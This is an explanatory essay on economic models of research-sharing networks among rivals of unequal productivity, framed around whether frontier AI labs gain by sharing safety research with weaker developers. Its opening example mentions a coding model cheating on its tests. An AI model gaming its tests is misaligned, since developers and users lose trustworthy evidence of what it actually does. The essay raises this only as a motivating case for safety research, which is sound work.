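# Research alliances between unequal AI developers and the frontier lab's incentive to share safety research

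## Research alliances between rivals and the case of equal firms

An R&D alliance is an agreement between firms to share research results while each sells its own products. The partners are often rivals. Drug makers, aircraft builders and computer firms all run joint projects with competitors, and the number of such agreements rose sharply in the 1990s (Goyal, Konovalov and Moraga-González, 2003, *Hybrid R&D*).

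AI developers face the same choice over safety research, which is work to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend and to detect when they do not. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a developer whose models are at or near the highest capability available. Smaller developers, such as Mistral in France and Moonshot in China, are behind the frontier labs and have less computing power.

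Suppose a frontier lab finds a cheap way to detect when a coding model has cheated on its tests. A smaller rival has the same problem and could use the method within weeks. Sharing it would make the rival's product safer and easier to sell. Without it, the rival must either pay to solve the problem itself or ship a worse system. The lab might want the rival's research in exchange, but a weaker rival may not have much to offer.

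Economists have modeled a version of this choice for ordinary industrial research, where a result makes a product cheaper to produce. The standard model, from *R&D Networks* (Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez, 2001), assumes that all firms are equally good at research and leaves out accidents and safety. It shows exactly when rivals will share, and that result is the benchmark for the case of unequal firms.

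### A game in three stages

In the first stage the firms form links, which are agreements between two firms to share research results. Both firms must consent to a link, either can end it alone, and setting it up costs nothing. In the second stage each firm, knowing who has linked with whom, chooses its research effort, the amount of costly research it does. In the third stage the firms compete to sell an identical product.

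Three firms can be drawn as the corners of a triangle, with a line between two corners standing for a link. There are four distinct patterns: no lines; one line, with the third firm left alone; two lines meeting at one firm, which economists call a star with that firm as its hub; and all three lines, which form the complete network, in which every firm has a link to every other.

Research lowers a firm's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón (2025), who restate the model in *The R&D Productivity Puzzle* before extending it to unequal firms, write the marginal cost of firm i as

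cᵢ = c̄ − eᵢ − (the sum of eⱼ over all partners j of firm i)

where c̄ is the cost before any research and eᵢ is the firm's effort. A partner's effort counts for exactly as much as the firm's own. The original model also allows some spillover, a benefit from another firm's research, to reach firms without a link. Alghamdi (2020), in *Linking R&D Spillovers to Market Structure and Its Impact on Equilibrium Results*, notes that effort falls as this leakage grows. The algebra here sets it at zero, so research reaches partners and nobody else.

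Effort e costs φe², where φ sets how expensive research is. The second unit of effort therefore costs three times as much as the first.

In the last stage the firms compete in quantities, a form of rivalry known as Cournot competition. Each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the whole amount: p = α − Q, with Q the total output of the industry and α the most any buyer would pay. A firm whose costs have fallen finds it worth producing more, which pushes the price down, and its rivals cut back. With n firms, each one ends up producing

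qᵢ = (α − n·cᵢ + the sum of all rivals' costs) / (n + 1)

and earning a profit of qᵢ² − φeᵢ². A cut of 1 in the firm's own cost therefore raises its output by n/(n + 1), while a cut of 1 in any single rival's cost lowers its output by 1/(n + 1). Most of the results follow from these two fractions.

### Why effort falls as links are added

When a firm with k partners in a market of n firms does one more unit of research, its own cost falls by 1, and so does the cost of each partner, all of whom compete with it. The firm's output rises by a net (n − k)/(n + 1). For three firms, this gain is 3/4 with no partners, 2/4 with one and 1/4 with two. Each new link reduces the firm's incentive to do research because it shares the results with one more competitor.

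When all firms have the same number of partners, the equations solve neatly. Every firm chooses the effort

e = (α − c̄)(n − k) / (φ(n + 1)² − (n − k)(k + 1))

which falls steadily as k rises. The cost reduction each firm enjoys is (k + 1) times this, since it draws on its own effort and that of k partners, and it behaves differently. It depends on the product (n − k)(k + 1), which is largest when k is (n − 1)/2, that is, when each firm has links to about half of its rivals. Up to that point the extra sources of research outweigh the drop in everyone's effort. Past it they do not.

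For four firms, with α − c̄ = 1 and φ = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Partners per firm | Effort | Cost reduction | Profit per firm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.020 | 0.535 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.316 | 0.044 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.058 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.054 | 0.671 |

Welfare here is the firms' joint profit plus consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. Four firms that share everything end up with the same production costs as four that share nothing, but each exerts a quarter of the effort at a sixteenth of the expense. Because of that saving, welfare is higher with full sharing than with none. But both the firms and their customers would be better off if each firm had two partners rather than three.

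### Why the complete network is stable all the same

Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez find out which links survive by testing for pairwise stability, a concept that the economists Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky introduced in 1996. A network is pairwise stable if no firm would earn more by cutting one of its links, and if any new link that would benefit one firm would hurt the other.

Consider a firm in the complete network that thinks of cutting off one partner. Hold everybody's effort fixed for the moment. As long as the link stands, each unit of the partner's research lowers the firm's own cost along with everyone else's, and adds 1/(n + 1) to the firm's output. After the cut the same unit still lowers the costs of all the other firms, which now take (n − 1)/(n + 1) away from it. The swing is n/(n + 1) per unit of the partner's effort. On the other side of the ledger, the firm no longer lowers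 its ex-partner's cost, and that is worth 1/(n + 1) per unit of its own effort. Since equal firms make equal effort, the loss is n times the gain. (The comparison leans entirely on the partner's research being worth as much as one's own, which is what a gap in productivity removes.)

Efforts do adjust after a cut, so the full solution needs more than this. For three firms it is short enough to work out completely. With α = 2, c̄ = 1 and φ = 1, the four drawings give:

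| Network | Profit of each firm | Joint profit | Total welfare | Pairwise stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 0.041 | 0.124 | 0.550 | No |
| One link | 0.188 for each partner, 0 for the third firm | 0.375 | 0.875 | Yes |
| Star | 0.161 for the hub, 0.057 for each of the others | 0.275 | 0.741 | No |
| Complete | 0.089 | 0.266 | 0.692 | Yes |

If firms 2 and 3 drop their link in the complete network, firm 1 becomes the hub of a star and its profit nearly doubles. Firms 2 and 3 each see their profit fall from 0.089 to 0.057, so they keep the link. The star is not stable, because its two outer firms would gain by linking with each other. The network with no links is not stable either, because any two firms can quadruple their profit by forming one.

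The result for the complete network does not depend on these numbers. Zirulia (2005) reports in *R&D networks with heterogenous firms* that Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez proved that the complete network is stable, and the empty one is not, for any number of equal firms. With four firms, the complete network is the only stable network in which every firm has the same number of partners. Zirulia likens the outcome to a prisoner's dilemma because the firms might all earn more with fewer links, but from any such arrangement two of them can gain an advantage by adding a link, and that advantage disappears once every firm has done the same.

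In the row with a single link, the two partners each exert an effort of 0.25, more than three times the level in the complete network, because only one competitor benefits from it. Their production cost drops to 0.5. The third firm's cost stays at 1, which equals the market price, so it sells nothing and leaves. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez (2000) had this case in mind when they observed, in a working-paper version of *R&D Networks*, that firms can drive rivals out of the market by choosing their alliances well. Buyers still pay slightly less than under full sharing, because the two remaining firms' extra research lowers the price by more than the loss of a seller raises it.

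The strength of this result depends on the cost of research. If φ is 2 instead of 1, the excluded firm stays in business, and the single link stops being stable because the excluded firm and either partner would now both gain from linking. The complete network then yields the highest joint profit of the four networks, by a very small margin, and the star yields the highest welfare. So the claim that rivals share too much is better supported when judged by welfare than by the firms' profits. Zirulia similarly finds that the complete network can be best for profits, and even for welfare, where research offers smaller gains.

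The stability test also has a weakness, because it allows only one link to change at a time. In the three-firm example, firms 1 and 2 would both do better if they dropped firm 3 together, since each would go from 0.089 to 0.188. Neither can get this gain alone, because a firm that cuts firm 3 by itself becomes an outer firm in a star. Zirulia applies a stricter test, which lets groups of firms add and cut several links at once, and finds that with four firms the complete network, in which every firm shares with every other, almost never passes. Such a joint move is plausible in an industry with a handful of leading firms whose managers know one another.

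### Firms in separate markets

All of this changes if the firms do not compete. Suppose each sells in a market of its own, so that a partner's lower cost takes no customers away. An extra unit of research then raises the firm's output by 1/2 however many partners it has, and the common level of effort becomes

e = (α − c̄) / (4φ − (k + 1))

which rises with k. Partners' research lowers the firm's cost, lower cost means more output, and with more output a further cost reduction applies to more units and is worth more. Take three firms with φ = 2 and α − c̄ = 1. In separate markets, going from no links to the complete network raises each firm's effort from 0.143 to 0.200 and roughly doubles its profit, from 0.286 to 0.560. In a shared market the same change lowers effort from 0.103 to 0.034.

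Without rivalry, any two firms that are not linked both want to form a link. Goyal and Moraga-Gonzalez find that the complete network, in which every firm is linked to every other, is then the only stable one, and that it also gives the highest industry profit and the highest welfare. A frontier lab and a firm that builds models for reading X-rays are close to this case, at least until the lab enters medicine.

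Most pairs of firms are partial rivals. König, Liu and Zenou find in *R&D Networks: Theory, Empirics and Policy Implications* that the complete network, where every firm collaborates with every other, is efficient when competition and the benefits from collaboration are weak. When both are strong, a star, where every other firm collaborates only with a central one, can give higher welfare.

Zirulia gives two reasons why effort falls among rivals: firms save money by relying on their partners' research, and they hold back because their research strengthens competitors. In this model, the second reason explains the fall. If reliance on partners were enough to reduce effort, it would also do so among firms in separate markets, but their effort rises.

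Rivalry does not always reduce research spending. In the 2001 model, each firm shares a single pool of research with every partner. Goyal and colleagues later let each firm split its spending between an in-house project and a separate joint project with each partner. Only the two firms involved receive a joint project's results, so a new partner gains nothing from the older projects. Firms then spend more on every project, including in-house work, as the number of joint projects grows. The complete network is again stable, and here it also gives the highest welfare, although with five or more firms profits would be highest if none collaborated. For a lab deciding what to offer a competitor, a joint project on one problem therefore differs from opening up its whole research programme, even when the two are equals.

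## How a productivity gap splits the gains from a link

Equal rivals keep sharing because a firm that cuts off a partner loses research as good as its own. If the partner produces very little, the firm loses almost nothing by cutting it off and still gains from keeping its own results away from a competitor. Heydari and colleagues work out how wide the productivity gap has to be before the firm benefits from cutting the link. Their paper, released in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, keeps the three stages of the equal-firm model. The only change is that some firms can do research more cheaply than others.

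### Measuring the gap

Let φᵢ be the research cost coefficient of firm i, so that a firm which lowers its own production cost by x spends φᵢx² to do it. From here on, φ without a subscript stands for the lowest of these coefficients, which belongs to the most productive firm. The relative productivity of firm i is

θᵢ = √(φ / φᵢ)

The most productive firm has θ = 1, and the others have values between 0 and 1. A firm whose coefficient is four times the lowest has θ = 0.5, so it gets half the cost reduction that the most productive firm gets for the same money.

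It helps to measure research effort, eᵢ, so that a given effort costs every firm the same amount, φeᵢ². The effort then lowers the firm's production cost by θᵢeᵢ, and the cost and profit equations become

cᵢ = c̄ − θᵢeᵢ − (the sum of θⱼeⱼ over all partners j of firm i)

πᵢ = qᵢ² − φeᵢ²

where c̄ is again the production cost before any research and qᵢ is the firm's output.

The results that follow depend on two assumptions. First, all firms start from the same cost c̄, so the stronger firm's only advantage is cheaper research, not a better product or a larger customer base. Second, a partner makes full use of whatever it receives, however poor it is at doing research itself.

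Differences in speciality can also draw firms together. In Zirulia's model, firms belong to two groups with different specialities, and both partners gain more from a link between groups because their research overlaps less. In a large range of cases with three firms, a single link between firms from different groups is the only network that no set of firms would want to rearrange. A productivity gap instead pushes firms apart because it makes the exchange one-sided.

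### What full sharing costs the stronger firm

Let η stand for the fraction (n − k)/(n + 1) from the equal-firm model, the output that a firm with k partners gains when its research lowers its own cost and theirs by 1. One more unit of effort now lowers those costs by θ instead of 1, so it raises output by θη and the firm's earnings before research costs by 2qθη. It also adds 2φe to the research bill. The firm stops where the two are equal:

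eᵢ = θᵢηᵢqᵢ / φ

So a firm does more research when it is good at research, when it shares the results with few competitors, and when it sells a lot.

In the complete network every firm draws on all the research in the industry. All production costs are therefore the same, all outputs are the same, and η is 1/(n + 1) for everyone. Only θ differs, and solving the equations gives

eᵢ = (α − c̄)θᵢ / ((n + 1)²φ − T)

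where α is the most that any buyer would pay and T is the sum of θ² over all the firms. With every θ equal to 1, this is the equal-firm formula for full sharing.

A less productive firm gets less out of each unit of effort and therefore also makes less effort, so its contribution θᵢeᵢ is proportional to θ². A firm with θ = 0.3 contributes 9% as much cost reduction as one with θ = 1.

In this example, two strong firms have θ = 1 and two weak firms have θ = 0.3, with α = 200, c̄ = 100 and φ = 3.52. This value of φ is at the edge of the range in which the proof in the paper's appendix guarantees that every firm does some research in every network. This and the later numerical examples are calculated from the equations of Heydari and colleagues. When all four firms share, each strong firm makes an effort of 1.165 and spends 4.78 on research, while each weak firm makes an effort of 0.350 and spends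 0.43. Every firm has a production cost of 97.46 and sells 20.51 units. The strong firms earn 415.8 each and the weak ones 420.1.

The strong firm pays eleven times as much for research as the weak firm but gains no market advantage from it. If it cut its effort to the weak firm's level, it would save 4.35 on research but lose 6.66 in earnings because its output would fall. Its best choice is therefore to do more research than its partners, even though it earns less than they do.

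This ranking holds well beyond the example. Heydari and colleagues say that two firms have a symmetric position if each has links to the same third firms. If two such firms also have a link with each other, they receive the same research and so have the same cost and output. Their efforts and profits then stand in the ratios

eᵢ/eⱼ = θᵢ/θⱼ

πᵢ/πⱼ = (φ − θᵢ²η²) / (φ − θⱼ²η²)

If firm i is the more productive of the two, the second ratio is below 1.

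### What changes when the link goes

Suppose one of the strong firms ends its link with one of the weak firms, and all the other links stay. Each of the two now has two partners instead of three, and its η doubles from 1/5 to 2/5. A unit of cost reduction now adds twice as much to the firm's output, because one fewer competitor benefits from it. Both firms roughly double their effort, but the strong firm's effort rises by much more because it started from a much higher level.

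| Firm | Effort | Production cost | Output | Research spending | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All four share* | | | | | |
| Each strong firm | 1.165 | 97.46 | 20.51 | 4.78 | 415.8 |
| Each weak firm | 0.350 | 97.46 | 20.51 | 0.43 | 420.1 |
| *One mixed link cut* | | | | | |
| Strong firm that cuts | 2.399 | 96.28 | 21.11 | 20.25 | 425.3 |
| Weak firm it cuts off | 0.644 | 98.49 | 18.90 | 1.46 | 355.8 |
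| Other strong firm | 1.210 | 96.09 | 21.30 | 5.16 | 448.6 |
| Other weak firm | 0.363 | 96.09 | 21.30 | 0.46 | 453.3 |

Cutting the link raises the strong firm's profit by 2.3% and lowers the weak firm's by 15.3%. Most of the strong firm's gain comes from its own research, which used to add 0.23 units to its output and now adds 0.96. The weak firm's research used to add 0.02 units to the strong firm's output but now reduces it by 0.12, because that research still lowers the costs of the other two firms. The strong firm's research spending also more than quadruples, which uses up well over half of what it gains in the market.

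The two firms that did nothing gain 7.9% each, because they still receive research from everybody, including the extra research the cut caused. Each strong firm would therefore prefer that the other make the cut.

The general formulas for two firms in a symmetric position without a link follow from a property of competition in quantities: the difference between two firms' outputs equals the difference between their costs. Here that difference is θᵢeᵢ − θⱼeⱼ. Combining it with the effort rule gives

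eᵢ/eⱼ = (θᵢ/θⱼ) × (φ − θⱼ²η) / (φ − θᵢ²η)

πᵢ/πⱼ = [(φ − θᵢ²η²) / (φ − θⱼ²η²)] × [(φ − θⱼ²η) / (φ − θᵢ²η)]²

In the example, removing the link raises the effort ratio from 3.33 to 3.72 and the profit ratio from 0.99 to 1.20. When firms are in a symmetric position, the more productive firm always earns less than its partner while they share and more once they stop.

It follows that the weaker firm wants any link that the stronger one wants. If the stronger firm prefers to share, then the profits rank like this:

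weaker firm with the link > stronger firm with the link > stronger firm without it > weaker firm without it

The weaker firm's two profits are at the ends of the chain, so it also gains from the link, and gains more than the stronger firm. Since both firms must consent to a link, the stronger firm's decision determines whether it forms.

A similar asymmetry appears when rivals pool data instead of research. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, let firms use data to train machine-learning models that lower their production costs, and ask when two competitors would both agree to combine their datasets. Their equations for competition in quantities imply that a firm gains from pooling only if

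2 × (the fall in its own cost) > γ × (the fall in its rival's cost)

where γ measures how similar the two products are and approaches 1 when they are nearly identical. The firm with less data always passes this test, because its own cost falls further. The firm with more data may not. In the simplest case, where the excess cost due to an imperfect model halves each time the data doubles, the data-rich firm refuses once it has more than √(2/γ) times as much data as its rival. That is about 1.4 times for near-identical products and 2 times for γ = 0.5.

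In this model the data already exist, so nobody chooses how much effort to make. Losing its lead is enough to make the stronger side reluctant to share, even if it doesn't have to pay for more research. Tsoy and Konstantinov also find that firms have more reason to share when their products are less alike and when the learning task is harder.

### When the complete network fails

The formulas for firms in a symmetric position rank the two partners' profits, but they do not show whether the stronger firm gains or loses by the link. Heydari and colleagues partly answer that question for the complete network in their Proposition 3, which establishes two thresholds for any given set of firms, θ* and θ**, both between 0 and 1, with θ* no higher than θ**. If any firm's productivity is below θ*, the complete network is not pairwise stable, because some stronger firm gains by cutting its link to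 that firm. If every firm's productivity is at or above θ**, the complete network is pairwise stable. When neither condition holds, the proposition does not determine whether the network is stable.

The proof compares the complete network with the same network missing the link between firms i and j. Lemma 1 gives the efforts in the complete network, by the formula above, and Lemma 2 gives the efforts when the link is missing. The second case can still be solved by hand because only i and j lose a partner, and all the other firms keep the same η.

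Lemma 3 then takes R, firm i's profit without the link divided by its profit with it, and follows R as firm j's productivity changes. When θⱼ is close to zero, firm i gives research away and receives almost nothing. For θᵢ = 1 the ratio then approaches

R = (X − 4)/(X − 1) × ((X − S − 1)/(X − S − 4))²

where X stands for (n + 1)²φ and S is the sum of θ² over the firms other than i and j. This is always above 1, so cutting pays. When θⱼ is close to θᵢ, the two firms are equals and R is below 1. In between, R falls steadily as θⱼ rises, so it passes through 1 exactly once. That crossing is firm i's threshold for firm j, and it is always lower than firm i's own productivity. A firm therefore never wants to drop a partner as productive as itself or more so.

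The proof extends the result from single links to the whole network by taking, for each firm, the highest threshold that any stronger firm applies to it. The lowest of these values is θ* and the highest is θ**. The two can differ because each threshold depends slightly on how productive the remaining firms are. For the four firms in the example, they are 0.482 and 0.488, so the undecided range between them is narrow.

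The evidence for other networks comes from simulations. Heydari and colleagues generate random networks of 20 firms, from no links to every possible link, with productivities drawn from three different distributions. They then add a link between two firms and record the change in profit. In each case they show, the more productive firm gains if its partner's productivity is above some threshold and loses if it is below. The less productive firm gains from a link to the most productive firm, however low its own productivity.

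### How wide the gap has to be

With two strong and two weak firms and φ = 3.52, the complete network fails once the weak firms' θ drops below about 0.49. At that point their research cost coefficient is about 4.2 times that of the strong firms, so a 20% or 50% gap in research costs is far too small to make the network fail.

A figure of this size is easiest to explain when research is very expensive. Output then hardly depends on the network, and cutting a link in the complete network doubles the effort of the two firms involved. Let x be the cost reduction that the strong firm supplied before the cut, and y the cost reduction from the weak firm. The cut changes the strong firm's profit in three ways.

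- Its own research is now twice as large and adds twice as much output per unit. Its contribution to the firm's output goes from x/(n + 1) to 4x/(n + 1), a gain of 3x/(n + 1).
- The weak firm's research has also doubled and now helps only the competitors. Its effect on the strong firm's output goes from y/(n + 1) to −2(n − 1)y/(n + 1), a loss of (2n − 1)y/(n + 1).
- The strong firm's research bill quadruples. By the effort rule the bill was qx/(n + 1), so it rises by 3qx/(n + 1).

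Each extra unit of output adds about 2q to earnings. Putting the three together, profit changes by

q × (3x − (4n − 2)y) / (n + 1)

and the cut pays if y/x is less than 3/(4n − 2). Since contributions are proportional to θ², the threshold for a partner of the most productive firm is

θ = √(3 / (4n − 2))

For any other stronger firm, the same figure applies to the ratio of its partner's productivity to its own. In this limit, the numbers of strong and weak firms in the rest of the market do not matter.

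| Firms in the market | Threshold for θ | Weak firm's cost coefficient, as a multiple of the strong firm's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 12.7 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 26 |

The more competitors a strong firm has, the weaker a partner it will accept. If it drops a partner, that partner keeps sharing with everyone else, so in a large industry many rivals' costs fall while the strong firm's do not. A strong firm is quickest to drop a weak partner in a market with three or four competitors.

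Most of this result holds even if every firm's effort stays fixed. A unit of the partner's research is then worth n times as much to the strong firm as withholding a unit of its own, just as it is among equal firms. But here the firms contribute different amounts, so cutting the link benefits the strong firm if the partner supplies less than 1/n as much research as it does. For four firms, that means a θ below 0.5. Letting efforts adjust lowers the threshold somewhat, mainly because the partner does more research after being cut off.

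### How much the strong firm loses by keeping the link

In the example, the strong firm gives up 2.3% of its profit by staying linked to a weak firm with θ = 0.3. As θ and the weak firm's contribution approach zero, the loss rises to only about 3.7%, the value given by the formula for R with X = 88 and S = 1. With three strong and three weak firms, and φ set by the same rule as before (6.86), the loss is at most about 0.9%.

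These percentages depend heavily on the cost of research. The table repeats the four-firm calculation for other values of φ, including φ = 1, the value used in the earlier table for four equal firms. φ = 1 is below the range the paper's proof covers, but all four firms still produce in both networks compared here.

| φ | Threshold for θ | Strong firm's gain from the cut, θ = 0.3 | Weak firm's loss, θ = 0.3 | Strong firm's gain as θ nears 0 |
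|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 11.4% | 51% | 15.7% |
| 3.52 | 0.49 | 2.3% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.7% | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The threshold hardly moves, but the money at stake changes by a factor of more than ten. When research is expensive, firms do little of it, so it has little effect on anyone's profit regardless of who shares with whom. At φ = 3.52, all the research in the industry lowers production costs by only 2.5%. Each firm would earn 400 without any research. Under full sharing, the industry's research adds 15.8 to the strong firm's profit, and cutting one weak partner would add another 9.5. That extra 9.5 is small compared with the firm's total profit but large compared with the 15.8 it already gains from research. The first row is a better guide to industries where research has a larger effect on costs.

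Still, in the middle row the strong firm would keep the link if it brought an added benefit worth more than 2.3% of profit. The weak firm has a reason to supply that benefit, since it would lose 64.3 if the strong firm cut the link, while the strong firm would gain only 9.5. But the model rules out payments between partners, so the weak firm cannot pay the strong firm to keep the link.

The strong firm's loss from sharing also depends on the assumption that a firm which is bad at producing research is as good as any other at using it. In this model, the partner that hurts the strong firm most produces almost no research of its own but can immediately use everyone else's. Zirulia points to evidence against this assumption from the economics of innovation. A firm's ability to evaluate and use a partner's results, which economists call absorptive capacity, requires some competence of its own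 in the field. If a weak firm can use only part of what it receives, its costs fall by less and the strong firm loses less by sharing.

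## Which alliances are stable when firms are unequal

Wide productivity gaps break up the complete network, but the proof of this doesn't show which links survive. Heydari and colleagues propose a clustered network (they call it "positive assortative"), in which firms link only to firms of similar productivity. With two strong and two weak firms, this network has two links, one between the strong firms and one between the weak ones. They support the proposal with computation, since their general proofs cover only the complete network.

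### What replaces full sharing

Heydari and colleagues keep the problem tractable by allowing only two levels of productivity, 1 for strong firms and θ for weak ones. Four firms have six possible links, which gives 64 possible networks. For each network, they use computer algebra to solve for every firm's profit, then check, over a range of values of θ and φ, whether the network is pairwise stable.

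With two strong and two weak firms, only three alliance networks are ever stable. The first two are the clustered network and the complete network. In the third, one strong firm links to all the others, the second strong firm links only to the first, and the two weak firms also link to each other.

The clustered network's threshold is easy to work out by hand if research is very expensive. All firms then produce nearly the same output q, and research adds to the profit of firm i

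(q²/φ) × [θᵢ²ηᵢ² + 2 × (the sum of θⱼ²ηⱼ² over its partners) − 2 × (the sum of θₖ²ηₖ(1 − ηₖ) over all other firms)]

The terms in brackets are the firm's own research net of its cost, its partners' research, and the harm done by research that reaches only its competitors. With four firms, the fraction η from the effort rule is 3/5 for a firm with one partner, 2/5 with two, and 1/5 with three.

In the clustered network every firm has one partner, and the brackets equal (27 − 24θ²)/25 for a strong firm. If it adds a link to a weak firm, they equal (22 − 4θ²)/25. The strong firm's profit therefore changes in proportion to 20θ² − 5, so it loses from the link whenever θ is below 0.50. The weak firm would gain in proportion to 20 − 5θ², so only the strong firm's refusal prevents the link.

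The earlier limit for the complete network with four firms was 0.46, so between 0.46 and 0.50 both networks are stable.

Cheaper research raises these limits and widens the overlap. The right-hand column below shows the solutions to the full equations with φ = 3.52, the value used in the earlier four-firm example.

| Network | Stable range of θ, very expensive research | Stable range of θ, φ = 3.52 |
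|---|---|---|
| Clustered | up to 0.50 | up to 0.62 |
| One strong firm linked to everybody | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Complete | 0.46 and above | 0.49 and above |

Where the ranges overlap, the firms' history matters. Four equal firms that share everything would keep doing so if two of them slipped to θ = 0.55, while firms that started out in two clusters would stay in them. The same four firms earn very different amounts in the three networks (θ = 0.55, φ = 3.52, α = 200, c̄ = 100):

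| Network | Profit of each strong firm | Profit of each weak firm | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 527 | 307 | 3,531 | 5,198 |
| One strong firm linked to everybody | 523 for the hub, 422 for the other | 368 | 3,471 | 5,153 |
| Complete | 420 | 423 | 3,398 | 5,085 |

The hub does well because the other strong firm shares with only one competitor and therefore does a lot of research. That research lowers the hub's production cost by 3.7, while the hub's own research lowers it by 1.3. The other strong firm could also take on a weak partner, but its profit would fall from 422 to 416.

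For six firms, three of each type, Heydari and colleagues find the same progression with one more step. First one strong firm links to everybody, then two, then all. They find no stable network in which a weak firm links to everybody while others do not.

The expensive-research formula can also be solved for larger markets. If half the firms are strong, the clustered network is stable up to θ = 1/√n, which is 0.41 for six firms and 0.32 for ten. In a market of ten firms, this limit falls from 0.55 with two strong firms to 0.17 with eight, while the complete network is stable above 0.28 in every case. The limit falls because a strong firm in a large cluster already shares its research with many competitors, so one more hurts it little. In simulations by Heydari and colleagues, the clustered network's range also shrinks as the share of strong firms rises, while the complete network's range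 does not change.

Clustering is therefore most likely when there are a few strong firms and many much weaker ones. With eight strong firms out of ten, neither network is stable when θ is between 0.17 and 0.28.

### Clustering gives higher welfare, with safety left out

Buyers do better when the industry splits into clusters than when all firms share research. In the four-firm example, total welfare would be 4,800 without any research. Research adds 398 under clustering and 285 under full sharing. All of the difference goes to buyers, since the four firms together earn slightly less under clustering. With fewer partners, the firms do enough extra research to outweigh the loss of sharing. When research is very expensive, the ratio of the gains from research under clustering to those under full sharing is 27 to 23 for any θ.

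Heydari and colleagues find the same ranking with six firms and conclude that improving the weak firms can reduce welfare, because it can bring back full sharing. If θ rises from 0.45 to 0.65 in the four-firm example, the only stable network changes from clustered to complete, and welfare falls from 5,186 to 5,112.

Adding strong firms can also lower welfare. In simulations with ten firms, Heydari and colleagues find that welfare in the clustered network rises and then falls as the share of strong firms grows. This is partly because clusters of uneven size have more links in total. Two clusters of five have 20 links, while a cluster of nine and a single outsider have 36, so in the uneven case most firms share with many rivals and do less research.

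Welfare also depends on how the links are arranged. When firms are evenly split between strong and weak and the productivity gap is wide, the clustered network gives much higher welfare than random networks with the same number of links. When nearly all firms are strong, or nearly all are weak, it gives lower welfare than the random networks.

All these comparisons measure welfare as profit plus consumer surplus. This excludes harm to outsiders, such as harm from an accident that a weak developer could have prevented with a strong developer's safety methods. So the ranking gives no reason to think that clustering is safer, and the excluded harm is larger when weak developers are cut off from those methods.

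### Models that predict other shapes

Clustering depends on the weak firm gaining much more than the strong firm from a link between them. If both gain equally, strong firms have less reason to avoid weak ones.

*Network Formation with Local Complements and Global Substitutes*, by Hsieh, König and Liu, studies firms whose production costs differ before any research. For given outputs qᵢ and qⱼ, a link adds ρqᵢqⱼ − ζ to each partner's profit, where ρ is the strength of the spillover between partners and ζ is the cost of the link. Both firms gain or lose the same amount, so they always agree on whether to link. Suppose four firms have outputs of 10, 6, 4 and 3, and a link is profitable when the product of the two firms' outputs is above 22. The largest firm then links to everyone, the two middle firms also link to each other, and the smallest links only to the largest.

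Such a network is called nested because a poorly connected firm's partners are also partners of the better connected firms. It is nearly the opposite of a clustered network, since the weakest firm's only partner is the strongest firm. Hsieh and colleagues find that when firms adjust their outputs and links over time and rarely make mistakes, the networks that persist are nested.

Besides the equal gains, their model differs from that of Heydari and colleagues in timing. A firm considering a link takes all current outputs as given, so it doesn't count the sales it will lose when its partner expands. Those lost sales are the strong firm's main reason for refusing a weak partner, so leaving them out favors mixed links. A frontier lab that expects to compete with its partner a year later would have to count them.

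In Zirulia's model of firms with different specialities, each partner can also use the same fraction of the other's research. One of three firms may have a speciality that neither of the others has. Zirulia finds that no star is ever stable. If the special firm is the hub, the two outer firms always gain by linking with each other. Both other firms want the special firm as a partner, so unless the specialities are close, neither earns more than it does in any stable network. Heydari and colleagues describe a 2012 version of the model in which firms with unique capabilities can become hubs. A smaller developer with a rare skill, such as an unusually good method for reading a model's internal workings, is more like a firm with a unique speciality than a weak firm with low θ.

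Networks can also become unequal because links are expensive. Goyal and Joshi (2000), in *Networks of Collaboration in Oligopoly*, start from identical firms and don't model how much research each firm chooses to do. Each link lowers both partners' production costs by a fixed amount and costs each partner a fixed sum. If links cost almost nothing and firms compete in quantities, every firm links to every other. If links are expensive, the industry can split into a dominant group whose members all link to each other and outsiders with no links.

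Two different networks are stable in an example with four firms, where α − c̄ is 10, each link lowers both partners' unit costs by 1, and each partner pays 2 for the link. In the first, all four firms link and each earns 0.76. In the second, three firms link and leave out the fourth, so the three earn 3.84 each and the outsider earns 0.64.

The dominant group survives because profit grows with the square of output. A new link adds 0.6 to either partner's output. This raises profit by 3.72 for a member of the group, which already sells 2.8 units, but by only 1.32 for the outsider, which sells 0.8. The link costs 2, so the outsider turns it down. In the model of Heydari and colleagues, the strong firm refuses instead.

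Here the group's members want to let the outsider in, and the joint gain of 5.04 exceeds the joint cost of 4, so a small payment from a member would persuade the outsider to join. Goyal and Joshi find that when firms can make such payments, star networks become stable for a range of link costs, with the hub subsidizing the other firms.

Their model also casts doubt on the welfare ranking. Because it includes no research effort that sharing could discourage, they find that full sharing is best for welfare in a wide range of cases where firms compete on quantity and links cost little. The claim that clustering is better therefore depends on how much firms cut their research when they have to share it.

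*Core-Periphery R&D Collaboration Networks* (Persitz) models firms that differ in productivity and form expensive links. Strong firms are better at both producing and using ideas. Ideas also travel beyond direct partners, losing value at each step. An idea is worth δw to a firm one link away from its source and δ²w to a firm two links away, where δ is below 1 and w depends on the types of the two firms. Firms don't compete for customers, so a link between two firms never hurts a third.

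One set of values that Persitz uses for w is 4 between two strong firms, 1 between a strong and a weak firm, and 0.5 between two weak firms. With δ = 0.5, the network depends on the cost of a link as follows:

| Cost of a link | Stable pattern |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | Everyone links to everyone |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | Strong firms link to everyone, weak firms only to strong ones |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Strong firms link to each other, and each weak firm links to one strong firm |
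| 0.5 to 1 | Strong firms link to each other, and weak firms have no links |

The first two patterns are the only stable ones at those costs. At higher costs, other networks can also be stable, but Persitz finds that all strong firms still link to each other in each of them.

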